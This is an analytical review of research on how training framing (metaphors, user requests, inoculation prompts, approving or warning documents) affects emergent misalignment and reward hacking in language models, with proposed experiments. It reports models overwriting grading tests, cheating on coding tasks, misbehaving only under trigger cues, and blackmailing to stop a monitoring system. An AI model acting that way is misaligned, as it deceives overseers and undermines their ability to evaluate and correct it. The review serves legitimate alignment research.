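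### Metaphors in corrective data

For the third intervention, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned Qwen3-32B on harmless medical answers to correct it, again masking either metaphors or random tokens. With 10 corrective examples, 24.5% of the model's answers to 200 questions were still at the highest level of harm in the metaphor-mask arm, against 16.5% in the random-mask arm. The rates were 16.0% and 14.0% with 50 examples, and 10.5% and 9.0% with 100. The gap with 10 examples is about twice its standard error, and the other two gaps are well below theirs.

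Masking metaphors made harmful examples less harmful and helpful examples less helpful. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that metaphors carry lessons across domains, whether the lessons are harmful or helpful. But the result could also occur if masking metaphors removes more meaning than masking random tokens, because removing important words weakens any lesson.

The last test by Hu and colleagues is the only one that replaces one metaphor with another. It used examples in the prompt, with no further training. In one harmless example answer about exercise, "fitness is a journey, not a two-week sprint" became "a voyage across the Pacific, not a two-week harbor cruise". The share of the model's answers at the highest level of harm rose from 20% to 40%. In another example, the body's "warning system" became its "dashboard check engine light", and the share fell from 40% to 20%. These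 are good minimal pairs, since the advice stays the same. But Hu and colleagues don't report how many questions they used, and as few as five could produce all four percentages. The results for the two unaltered prompts also differed by 20 points, as much as the results changed with either new metaphor.

### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained models on the same set of facts written with metaphor A, with metaphor B and literally. Two recent papers come close. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, rewrote the answers, but not the questions, in 18,447 conversations containing risky advice. They used poetry, Shakespearean English, German and capital letters. Comparing the poetic version with the original would test the effect of poetry with the advice held roughly constant, which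 isn't possible with the poems of Hu and colleagues. However, O'Brien and colleagues were studying a way to prevent misalignment, and their main results average over the styles. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, made models write more metaphors by altering their internal activity while they processed the prompt. They measured how often metaphors appeared, but not whether the models' recommendations changed.

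The missing experiment should use a new scenario, such as an invented hospital with too few nurses, because models have probably seen the crime report in training. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) raises the possibility that a model has learned how a framing experiment is supposed to turn out and acts accordingly. One version of the hospital report calls the shortage a leak, another calls it a drought, and a third just says that there are too few nurses. All three then give the same figures: 1,200 nurses four years ago and 950 now, with more resignations and fewer new recruits each year. The figures support both keeping the current nurses, perhaps with better pay or shifts, as a leak suggests, and bringing in more from elsewhere, as a drought suggests.

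A researcher could write several hundred such reports about different hospitals and have one model produce every version, including the literal one. Hu and colleagues avoided literal paraphrase because it may change the tone or meaning, but here its accuracy can be checked against the list of facts. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) gives a usable prompt for removing metaphors and idioms while keeping the meaning. The metaphor should come in the first sentence, so that it can affect how the model interprets the figures that follow. The experiment should include two literal versions, a "shortage" and a "dire shortage", because of the severity ratings for "problem" and "horrific problem". The main result is the difference between the leak and drought versions, and the literal versions give a rough idea of which metaphor affected the model.

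Two more arms could use the same words literally, mentioning a leak in the hospital's car park or a drought in the region. They would serve the same purpose as asking for synonyms of "beast". If these arms differed from each other as much as the metaphor arms did, the models would have responded to the words alone.

After training, each model answers a question about a nurse shortage at a new hospital, described in literal terms. It chooses from a list of options, half for keeping nurses and half for recruiting them. Before any training, human raters should match the options to the metaphors, which would prevent another dispute over which metaphor an option fits, like the one over neighbourhood watch. A second set of questions, about a shortage of bus drivers, would test whether the effect extends to other shortages. Results from human readers suggest planning for an effect of about 4 points.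 With a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, detecting that effect takes seven seeds per arm, or 28 models for the two metaphors and the two literal versions. Each run should use its own set of rewrites.

The same design could test Hu and colleagues' explanation more directly than masking does. Each arm would contain the same harmful medical advice, written with metaphors from computer security in one ("get past your body's firewall"), metaphors from law in another ("overrule your body's verdict") and no metaphors in a third. If metaphors carry harmful behaviour into the domain they borrow from, the security arm should do worst on security questions and the legal arm on legal ones. If both metaphor arms got worse on both kinds of question by the same amount, the cause would more likely be figurative writing in general, or something else the two rewrites share.

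## Experiments that keep the answers and change the request

Most experiments on wording and metaphor change the text that the model learns to write, which can also change that text's length, fluency and stray habits. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the assistant's answer identical and changing only the user's request or the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. If the loss counts only the answer, the model learns to predict the same tokens in both arms. This is the cleanest kind of pair, because the answers don't differ in length, layout or author.

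Changing the request changes what the answer means, even if the answer stays the same. An assistant that gives faulty code is helping a user who asked for it but harming one who wanted working code. One arm's training prompts may also resemble the test prompts less than the other arm's do, and this turned out to be the more serious problem.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues used such a pair in the experiment that made emergent misalignment known, which they published in 2025 and again in a journal version in 2026. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, reused its datasets and describe the three arms:

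| Arm | User's request | Assistant's answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | an ordinary coding task | code with a security flaw and no warning | yes |
| Educational-insecure | a coding task, with a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code | the same flawed code | no |
| Secure | an ordinary coding task | secure code | no |

In the educational arm, a user might explain that they teach a secure coding course and need vulnerable examples for their students. The reasons and their wording vary across requests. The test consists of open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. After training on the insecure arm, 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, including praise of Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

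The secure arm is a weaker control than the educational one. Domingues and colleagues found that the secure and insecure datasets have few prompts in common, although Dubiński and colleagues describe their requests as the same. The insecure and educational arms have the same answers, so the difference in their results must come from the requests.

Betley and colleagues' explanation is that a legitimate purpose removes the implication of malice. Suppose that 1% of the characters a model could imitate are malicious. A malicious character answers an ordinary request with insecure code 90% of the time, and any other character does so 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the probability of malice from 1% to 15%, and three independent ones raise it to 98%. But if the user asks for insecure code and both kinds of character supply it 90% of the time, the probability stays at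 1% however many examples the model sees.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this difference in the training signal. Giordani computed gradients for examples from both arms, using one set of weights in the Qwen model. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would change those weights. After Giordani subtracted the average gradient, gradients were often similar within an arm and often unrelated or opposed between arms. The request therefore changes what the model would learn from the same answer.

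Giordani also concludes that the two framings may push the model in opposing directions, but subtracting an average taken over both arms can create that opposition. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two groups independently turned this idea into a technique, inoculation prompting, in 2025. Researchers add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they test the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction, the model picked up both habits. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the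 model later answered unrelated questions in English, though still often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

They then trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it without the prompt, so the framing had not stopped them from learning the task. The same was true of models from Betley and colleagues' educational arm, which wrote insecure code about as often as models from the insecure arm.

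To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Tan and colleagues trained on the same insecure code with four different system prompts:

| System prompt during training | Reduced broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| a malicious, evil assistant | yes |
| a model whose code often has a subtle error | yes |
| a model that notices that users often ask for code | no |
| a meaningless string of characters | no |

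Adding any system prompt lengthens the training prompts and makes them differ from the test prompts, which have no system prompt. Either change might weaken the effect of training on later behaviour. The prompt about users asking for code is a placebo that closely follows the wording of the prompt about subtle errors but replaces the mention of errors with a harmless sentence. Misalignment remained with the placebo, so neither the added text nor the mismatch was enough to explain the reduction.

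Another experiment kept the prompt's wording fixed and varied what the model had learned about it beforehand. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". They then trained it on more German answers, always with the system prompt "You are Alice". When they addressed it as Bob, it still answered in Spanish. When they skipped the first round of training, it answered in German as Bob too. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar with a 120-billion-parameter model. A system prompt that named an invented "quarantine" mode reduced misalignment only if the model had first been trained on documents explaining that mode.

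Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate work with the same main title, tested the technique in four settings, mostly with at least five seeds. In one, a Llama model learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. Including this rule in the training instructions made the model rely on it less afterwards. An instruction that gave the same rule for "shoe size" instead of ambiance worked much worse. In another setting, the model trained on programs that cheat by passing only the visible test. Asking for cheating in the training prompts made the model cheat less afterwards, while unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" had much less effect.

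Small changes of wording can matter as much as the topic. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less likely to agree with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Tan and colleagues found that "You are malicious" nearly eliminated misalignment, while "You are evil" had much less effect. They also trained a model on numbers written by an owl-loving teacher. A prompt about hating owls blocked the transfer of the preference and one about loving birds did not, so mentioning owls mattered more there than the attitude towards them.

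Inoculation's success at reducing agreement with users' mistakes may also be narrower than it looks. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a rebuilt version of the maths task from Wichers and colleagues and found that inoculation rarely led the model to reject the user's error and give the correct answer.

Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, no instruction made the untrained model cheat, yet several suppressed cheating well after training. This may not contradict Tan and colleagues' explanation. An instruction could raise the probability of a cheating answer from one in a billion to one in a million, which would make the training answer less surprising without producing any cheating in a sample.

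### When irrelevant prompts also work

The placebo result does not hold everywhere. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated and extended seven setups from the two studies with weaker models. After training on insecure code, one irrelevant system prompt significantly reduced misalignment. Training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" also reduced it, compared with using the latter for both. The same happened with bad medical advice and reward hacking. In the Spanish and capitals setup, irrelevant prompts did not suppress either habit.

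Each point in these comparisons comes from a single seed, so one irrelevant prompt that stands out could be due to chance. The drop after swapping one ordinary prompt for another is less likely to be chance, because it appeared with three datasets. Riché and Warncke conclude that a mismatch between training and test explains part of inoculation's effect in some setups, but they can't say how much.

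They also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, which removed the reduction in misalignment for insecure code. The fixed prompt may have worked as a marker for when to misbehave, but the paraphrases may also have been less effective as requests, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A fixed marker can't explain the result in Betley and colleagues' educational arm, where the wording of the requests varied, although a model could learn to recognise their common theme.

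Riché and Warncke raise another objection. If the answers are exactly what was requested in the prompt, the model may already be able to produce them. It would then learn almost nothing from training and look well behaved for that reason. This does not explain the educational models or Tan and colleagues' inoculated ones, since both learned to write insecure code.

### Misbehaviour that returns with the context

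If a model has tied a behaviour to its training context, ordinary test questions will not reveal it. Dubiński and colleagues therefore added cues from the training data to the test prompts. They call misbehaviour that appears only with such cues conditional misalignment. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

| Model | Training data | Cue in the test prompt | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
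| GPT-4o | insecure code | coding context | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | coding template | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | coding template | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | educational-insecure | educational purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | educational-insecure | educational purpose | near 0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | answers matching Hitler's biography, inoculated | inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

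The educational rows matter most for the three-arm experiment. Seven GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data looked harmless under ordinary questions, but misbehaved when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code had misbehaviour rates near zero with the same note, so the note alone was not the cause. GPT-4o showed no clear effect with this note or with a coding template (0.4%). These two tests therefore leave the original conclusion about GPT-4o in place, though another cue might still bring out misbehaviour.

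The mixed datasets show that conditional misalignment doesn't require special framing of the request. Adding 10% ordinary conversation was enough to keep the effect of insecure code from showing up in answers to the standard questions. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the coding template to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the template.

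Inoculated models can give misaligned answers to prompts that seem harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt. Prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers from these models, but not from the original GPT-4.1 or from models trained on secure code. The comparison didn't include models trained on insecure code without inoculation, so it doesn't show whether inoculation created this sensitivity or only failed to remove it.

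The experiment with Hitler's biography does have an uninoculated arm. The data contained 90 questions about personal matters, answered as Hitler might have, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The uninoculated model gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked for its own in the format of those 90 questions. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated these answers in nine of ten models, and Dubiński and colleagues left the tenth out of the further tests. The nine gave Hitler's name nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the seed. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the name back. After training with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts had this effect.

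It also matters which model wrote the answers. In another dataset, the assistant gives confident wrong answers to trivia questions, and the inoculation prompt says that it does so on purpose. Under that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, and to 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Using the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

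Reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning of the model that wrote them and 6.3% when Dubiński and colleagues removed it. They suggest that the reasoning works like a longer inoculation prompt, because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer.

Framing the request can therefore change when a behaviour appears without preventing the model from learning it. The stated purpose also seems to have made the models learn less misalignment overall. The educational GPT-4.1 models reached 7.1% with their cue, against 43.3% for the models trained mostly on plain insecure code with theirs, although the comparison is rough because the cues differ. Wichers and colleagues found both patterns when they explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour at test time. Inoculation made two of six models more willing to comply, while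 the model trained on toxic replies became less toxic.

### Finding and narrowing the triggers

Testing a few likely cues is not a reliable way of finding the ones that work. Tan and colleagues saw misalignment return under "You write secure code", which has little in common with the malicious-assistant prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a better guide inside the model. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, always with the malicious-assistant prompt. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. (Their criterion for a misaligned answer is stricter than Tan and colleagues', so rates from the two studies are not comparable.)

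Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state, its internal activity just before it begins to answer, on many test prompts and measured its similarity to the average hidden state on the inoculated training examples. In the smaller model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. In a second experiment, where inoculation had suppressed writing in capitals, hidden-state similarity again predicted which prompts brought the habit back (0.90), but text similarity did not (−0.24).

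The result is correlational, because Kwon and colleagues did not alter the hidden states to see whether the behaviour changed. The result can still save work, because a researcher can rank many candidate prompts by hidden-state similarity without generating any answers, and then test the most similar ones in full.

Another approach is to vary the model's training contexts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied data in which nearly every example shows both a wanted and an unwanted trait. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small set of clean examples that show only the wanted trait. These made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training positions. They gave the clean examples varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, including direct negations of the inoculation prompt.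 All other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

For the key comparison, which again keeps the answers identical, Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained a second arm on the same examples, repeated equally often, but with the inoculation prompt on all of them. On average across six combinations of model and traits, with three seeds each, the arm with varied prompts showed less of the unwanted trait when not asked for it, and more of the wanted one. The improvement over the second arm must therefore come from the prompts on the clean examples.

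The method depends on the clean examples being free of the unwanted trait. Mistakenly putting examples with the trait under the varied prompts made it appear substantially more often, while inoculating clean examples did little harm. The models also still showed the trait when a prompt asked for it.

### Testing each arm in several contexts

These results mean that a framing does not have a single effect. The difference between the framed and neutral arms can be negative in one test context and positive in another. Researchers should therefore test every arm in at least three contexts: a neutral one, one that matches the training framing, and one with the opposite meaning. In the following invented results, the neutral test can't distinguish the three framed models:

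| Model | Neutral | Matching | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unframed | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Framed, behaviour mostly prevented | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Framed, behaviour tied to the framing | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Framed, behaviour tied to related words | 2% | 20% | 12% |

A high rate of misbehaviour in the matching context does not by itself show a learned trigger, because a model told "You are a malicious, evil assistant" may simply be following the instruction. To check for this, the researcher gives the same prompts to the starting model and to the model trained on harmless answers. Testing in the opposite context also helps, because obedience can't explain misbehaviour under a prompt that forbids it.

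The neutral context should be equally unfamiliar to both arms. If the framed arm trains with a system prompt and the unframed arm without one, testing without a system prompt is more likely to elicit the behaviour the unframed arm learned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) avoids this in an experiment on risky financial advice by giving every training example a system prompt. Examples without a trigger get one of four ordinary prompts, so both arms have system prompts and differ in what those prompts contain. When the bad advice had a trigger and the researchers added clean data without the trigger, misalignment still disappeared under every prompt that lacked the trigger. With the trigger, misalignment stayed the same or rose slightly.

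*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) runs nearly the full set of tests. It compares five ways of training on harmful data, each tested with no system prompt and with the inoculation prompt restored, and also tries generic prompts, paraphrases and indirect references to a persona. Testing in more contexts requires no further fine-tuning, so an experiment with three arms and seven seeds requires training 21 models whether each is tested in one context or ten.

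## Documents that approve or disapprove of the same AI behaviour

A user's stated purpose can change what a model learns from an answer. A writer's approval or disapproval in a document about AI systems might have a similar effect, even though the document contains no request to follow and no answer to imitate. For example, the writer could describe an assistant that cheats on a test and say that the cheating was either fine or disgraceful.

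Studies of such documents often merge two variables. One is how the AI system in the document behaves, and the other is the writer's verdict on that behaviour. Crossing them gives four kinds of document, shown here with invented sentences:

| | The writer approves | The writer disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cheats | The assistant edited the test so that its program passed, and the team was right to be pleased. | The assistant edited the test so that its program passed, and the team was right to be angry. |
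| The AI is honest | The assistant reported that its program had failed the test, and the team was right to be pleased. | The assistant reported that its program had failed the test, and the team was right to be angry. |

Most real writing condemns cheating or praises honesty, so it covers only two of the four combinations of behaviour and verdict. If a researcher compares those two, both the behaviour and the verdict differ, and either could explain the result. To isolate the effect of approval, the researcher has to compare a document that approves of a behaviour with one that disapproves of the same behaviour.

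It matters to developers whether models learn differently from approving and disapproving documents, because much writing about AI misbehaviour is critical of it. If models learn the behaviour regardless of whether the document approves of it, a warning about cheating assistants could encourage cheating as much as an endorsement would.

### Documents about Claude and reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested whether documents that discuss a behaviour make a model trained on them more likely to show it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents about fictional versions of Claude. In the pro-hacking set, Claude wants to maximise its reward above all else and exploits flaws in its scoring whenever it can. In the anti-hacking set, Claude wants to fulfil the user's intent and never exploits such flaws.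 The sets also differ on whether Anthropic's training tasks are secure and whether hacking or following the user's intent earns reward more efficiently. Neither set contains demonstrations of reward hacking.

None of these facts is a judgement of the behaviour, so the pair varies the behaviour, while approval depends on the tone Claude 3.5 Sonnet happened to use.

Hu, Wright and colleagues compared word frequencies and found that terms related to AI and reward hacking were about equally common in both sets. If a model had only become more familiar with the topic, its behaviour should have changed in the same direction whichever set it was trained on.

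The pro-hacking set has 149.9 million tokens and the anti-hacking set has 92.3 million, because the pro-hacking set includes three additional facts that link the pursuit of reward to hacking. To check whether size mattered, the researchers tested the models at several points during training. Most of the change in behaviour had happened by step 64, after about 59 million tokens, which is less than one pass through the smaller set. The number of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in behaviour. The three additional facts still could, since the model had probably trained on many documents about them by then. Training again without those documents would show whether they do.

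The main test used requests that tempt a model to cut corners, such as a request for a highly persuasive review of a phone. A classifier then judged whether the answer did so, for example by exaggerating the phone's features. These are the percentages of answers with reward hacking for the two most capable models, an internal base model called XL and a base model from the Claude Haiku line:

| Model | Before | After pro-hacking documents | After anti-hacking documents |
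|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

The two arms differ by 5.6 points for XL and 4.3 for Haiku. The increases are larger than the decreases, but a rate below 5% has little room to fall. Among the smaller models, the pro-hacking documents didn't increase hacking at size L, which the researchers could not explain. The anti-hacking documents didn't reduce it at size S, perhaps because this model gave irrelevant or off-task answers 10 to 15% of the time, even before training on the documents.

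Hu, Wright and colleagues also looked for reasoning about how to maximise reward in the models' scratchpads. Such reasoning rose from 0.5% of XL's answers to 7.3% after training on the pro-hacking documents, and to 2.2% after training on the anti-hacking ones. Some of the anti-hacking documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, and the model seems to have learned to think about reward from them, even though Claude behaves well in them.

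Some of these effects persisted after later training. The researchers first gave the Haiku models a minimal round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers. In Python tasks, the pro-hacking model then tried to overwrite the test that graded it 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents and 0.01% for the anti-hacking model. More realistic post-training removed the increase in overwriting and nearly all of the increase in deception. The pro-hacking documents still led to slightly more reward hacking after every kind of post-training, although some of these differences may be due to chance. The reduction in reward hacking from the anti-hacking documents persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised fine-tuning.

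An effect can also stay hidden until later training brings it out. In another experiment, none of the models reasoned much about reward after fine-tuning on helpful answers. After further training on tasks that rewarded hacking, all of them hacked more, but the models that had trained on pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others.

### Aligned and misaligned choices in pretraining

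Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added their documents much earlier in training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. For two models, they added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data. These included news articles, research papers and science fiction in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI takes the aligned option in one set and the misaligned option in the other, with an explanation of why it rejected the alternative. For another model, they instead filtered out most of the text about AI.

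The test questions offer the same kind of choice. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers wrote documents to match 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each, and held out another 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. These are the percentages of misaligned choices before any post-training:

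| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 |
| Misaligned documents in the last tenth of training | 67 | 60 |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 74 | 68 |

The aligned documents lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 36 points, and their effect extended to the held-out questions. Misaligned documents spread throughout training raised the rate by only 6 points and had no effect on the held-out questions. Much of this apparent asymmetry depends on timing. Misaligned documents added near the end raised the rate by 22 or 29 points, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Each question had two options, so a rate of 51% is also no different from guessing.

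Much of the text that the filter removed describes AI systems in negative terms, and the filtered model made fewer misaligned choices. Critical writing about dangerous AI may therefore teach some of the behaviour it criticises. However, the filter removed over 9% of the pretraining documents, including neutral articles about machine learning, so the result can't be attributed to the critical ones.

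In many of the aligned documents, the AI considers the misaligned option before rejecting it, and those documents still greatly reduced misaligned choices. Mentioning misbehaviour is therefore not enough to teach it. The models learned from what the AI did, but it is unclear whether the writer's opinion of those actions also mattered, because Tice and colleagues didn't vary that separately.

All the models then went through the same post-training, after which one result reversed. Without a system prompt, the model given misaligned documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices on 27% of the questions with matching documents, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. On the held-out questions, the figures were 19% and 29%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The models that received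 misaligned documents late stayed well above the ordinary model, at 45% and 46%.

The reversal could also be an accident of one training run. The models with late documents share their pretraining with the ordinary model, while the one that reversed comes from a separate pretraining run. Tice and colleagues did only one run per condition, and their standard errors of 1 or 2 points cover only differences in question wording and order. The reversed model's misalignment had also fallen substantially before post-training, while it was still training on misaligned documents, and they have no explanation for this.

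### Documents that call reward hacking acceptable

In the experiments on Claude and on pretraining, the two sets of documents differed mainly in how the AI behaved. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) instead wrote documents to change what reward hacking means. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) in which reward hacking is compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tasks. They hoped a model trained on these documents could later learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways, much as it can when the training prompt says hacking is acceptable.

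The fine-tuned model described reward hacking more favourably than the original model did, even when directly challenged in debates, and was more approving of its own hacks.

Jose and Stastny then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong but easy to cheat. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague for misconduct. Without the documents, five models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With the documents, four such models scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The ranges don't overlap, and the p-value of 0.008 is the smallest possible when comparing five runs with four. In models without the documents, a training prompt that called hacking acceptable prevented most of the misalignment.

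Even before reinforcement learning, the documents made the model more willing to use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, but they didn't make it more misaligned on the other measures. Leaving out the monitoring test does not change the conclusion (p = 0.016).

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between reward hacking and misalignment. They argue that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. To test this, they trained another model on about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, this model justified its answers to ethical questions by consequences much more often. The original model did not do so after the same reinforcement learning.

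Approving documents didn't prevent misalignment in this experiment, but the effect of approval is unknown because no models were trained on documents that condemned the same hacks or described them neutrally. The models given approving documents were trained on 200 million tokens about reward hacking and the comparison models on none, so the extra misalignment could come from the topic alone. Approval might even have reduced it. Documents that condemned the hacks might have led to scores of 0.6.

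A model's favourable statements about a behaviour are also a poor guide to what it will do. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choosing crews for trading ships. The models were trained on documents about dispatchers who either follow a charter or maximise profit, and then on 8,192 example decisions that suited both motives. When the motives conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, but in conversation the model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

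### Permission limited to one context

The documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to define their "quarantine" mode also permit misbehaviour, but the result was better. They describe AI systems that give dangerous advice, deceive people or help malicious users in this mode and behave normally outside it. Commentary in the documents explains that the mode allows this misbehaviour for safety research. After fine-tuning on risky advice in quarantine mode, the model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time on broad tests outside the mode, compared with 41% without the documents.

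A model trained on documents full of AI misbehaviour and then on bad advice can behave better than a model trained on the same bad advice without the documents. The documents' permission for the misbehaviour may have helped. But the documents also describe AI systems as well behaved outside the mode in which they misbehave, and the model could have learned this regardless of what the documents allowed.

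O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents in which nothing unsafe happens in quarantine mode. In one set, the AI behaves equally well inside and outside the mode. In the other two, the mode makes it relate every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, these documents reduced broad misalignment by 13 points, compared with 20 points for the documents about unsafe behaviour, so about two-thirds of the benefit didn't require unsafe behaviour or permission for it. On questions about risky advice, the reduction was 9 points with the harmless documents and 32 with the documents about unsafe behaviour.

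In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, the harmless documents did not confine misalignment to quarantine mode. What the documents describe therefore matters, but how much depends on the type of training. O'Brien and colleagues had no set of documents in which the AI misbehaves in quarantine mode and the commentary condemns it, so they too could not separate the effect of permitting misbehaviour from the effect of describing it.

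### Documents with warnings

A small experiment from 2026 compared plain documents with versions that carried warnings. The plain documents described ways to cheat on coding tests. For the other arm, a language model added warnings at the start and end of each document that its content was false. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on each set with two seeds and averaged several misalignment tests. These are the scores before any reinforcement learning:

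| Seed | Plain | With warnings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.062 | 0.147 | +0.085 |
| Second | 0.142 | 0.073 | −0.069 |
| Mean | 0.102 | 0.110 | +0.008 |

The warnings appeared to more than double misalignment with the first seed and to halve it with the second. The average difference is 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.077, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the warnings helped or hurt.

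The warnings didn't stop the model from learning the content. Both kinds of document made it mention the cheats more often when asked about reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, models trained on either kind also cheated more than the model trained without the documents, though with only two runs each. They mostly used a simpler trick, writing the expected answers directly into the program.

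The untrained model scored 0.023, and models trained on documents with warnings about two unrelated false claims scored 0.043 and 0.032. Warnings alone therefore don't seem to cause much misalignment. But these warnings label the content as false, which is different from disapproving of it.

The warnings that Enkhbayar (2025) studied in *Learning from Negative Examples* are closer to disapproval. They told readers not to use a piece of code because it was vulnerable. Models trained with the warnings reproduced the flagged content 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained on it directly, and the difference was not statistically significant. Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context and not why it appeared there. But reproducing a piece of code shows that a model has learned it, and is weak evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

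### Description or approval

The studies fall into the two-by-two as follows, with an extra column for documents whose verdict the researchers did not control:

| | Approves or permits | Verdict not controlled | Disapproves or denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI misbehaves | Jose and Stastny; O'Brien and colleagues (in one mode) | Hu, Wright and colleagues (pro-hacking); Tice and colleagues (misaligned); plain documents about cheats | the same documents with warnings |
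| The AI behaves well | – | Hu, Wright and colleagues (anti-hacking); Tice and colleagues (aligned) | – |

No study compares documents that approve of an AI behaviour with documents that disapprove of the same behaviour. The closest comparison, between plain documents and warnings, concerned truth and used two seeds per arm.

One explanation of the results is that models learn what documents describe and are largely unaffected by whether the documents approve of it. This fits the experiments on Claude and on pretraining, where changing the behaviour of the AI in the documents was enough to change the model's behaviour. It also fits Enkhbayar's warnings and the failure of Jose and Stastny's approving documents. It could also explain the quarantine experiment, if the models learned when AI systems misbehave and when they do not.

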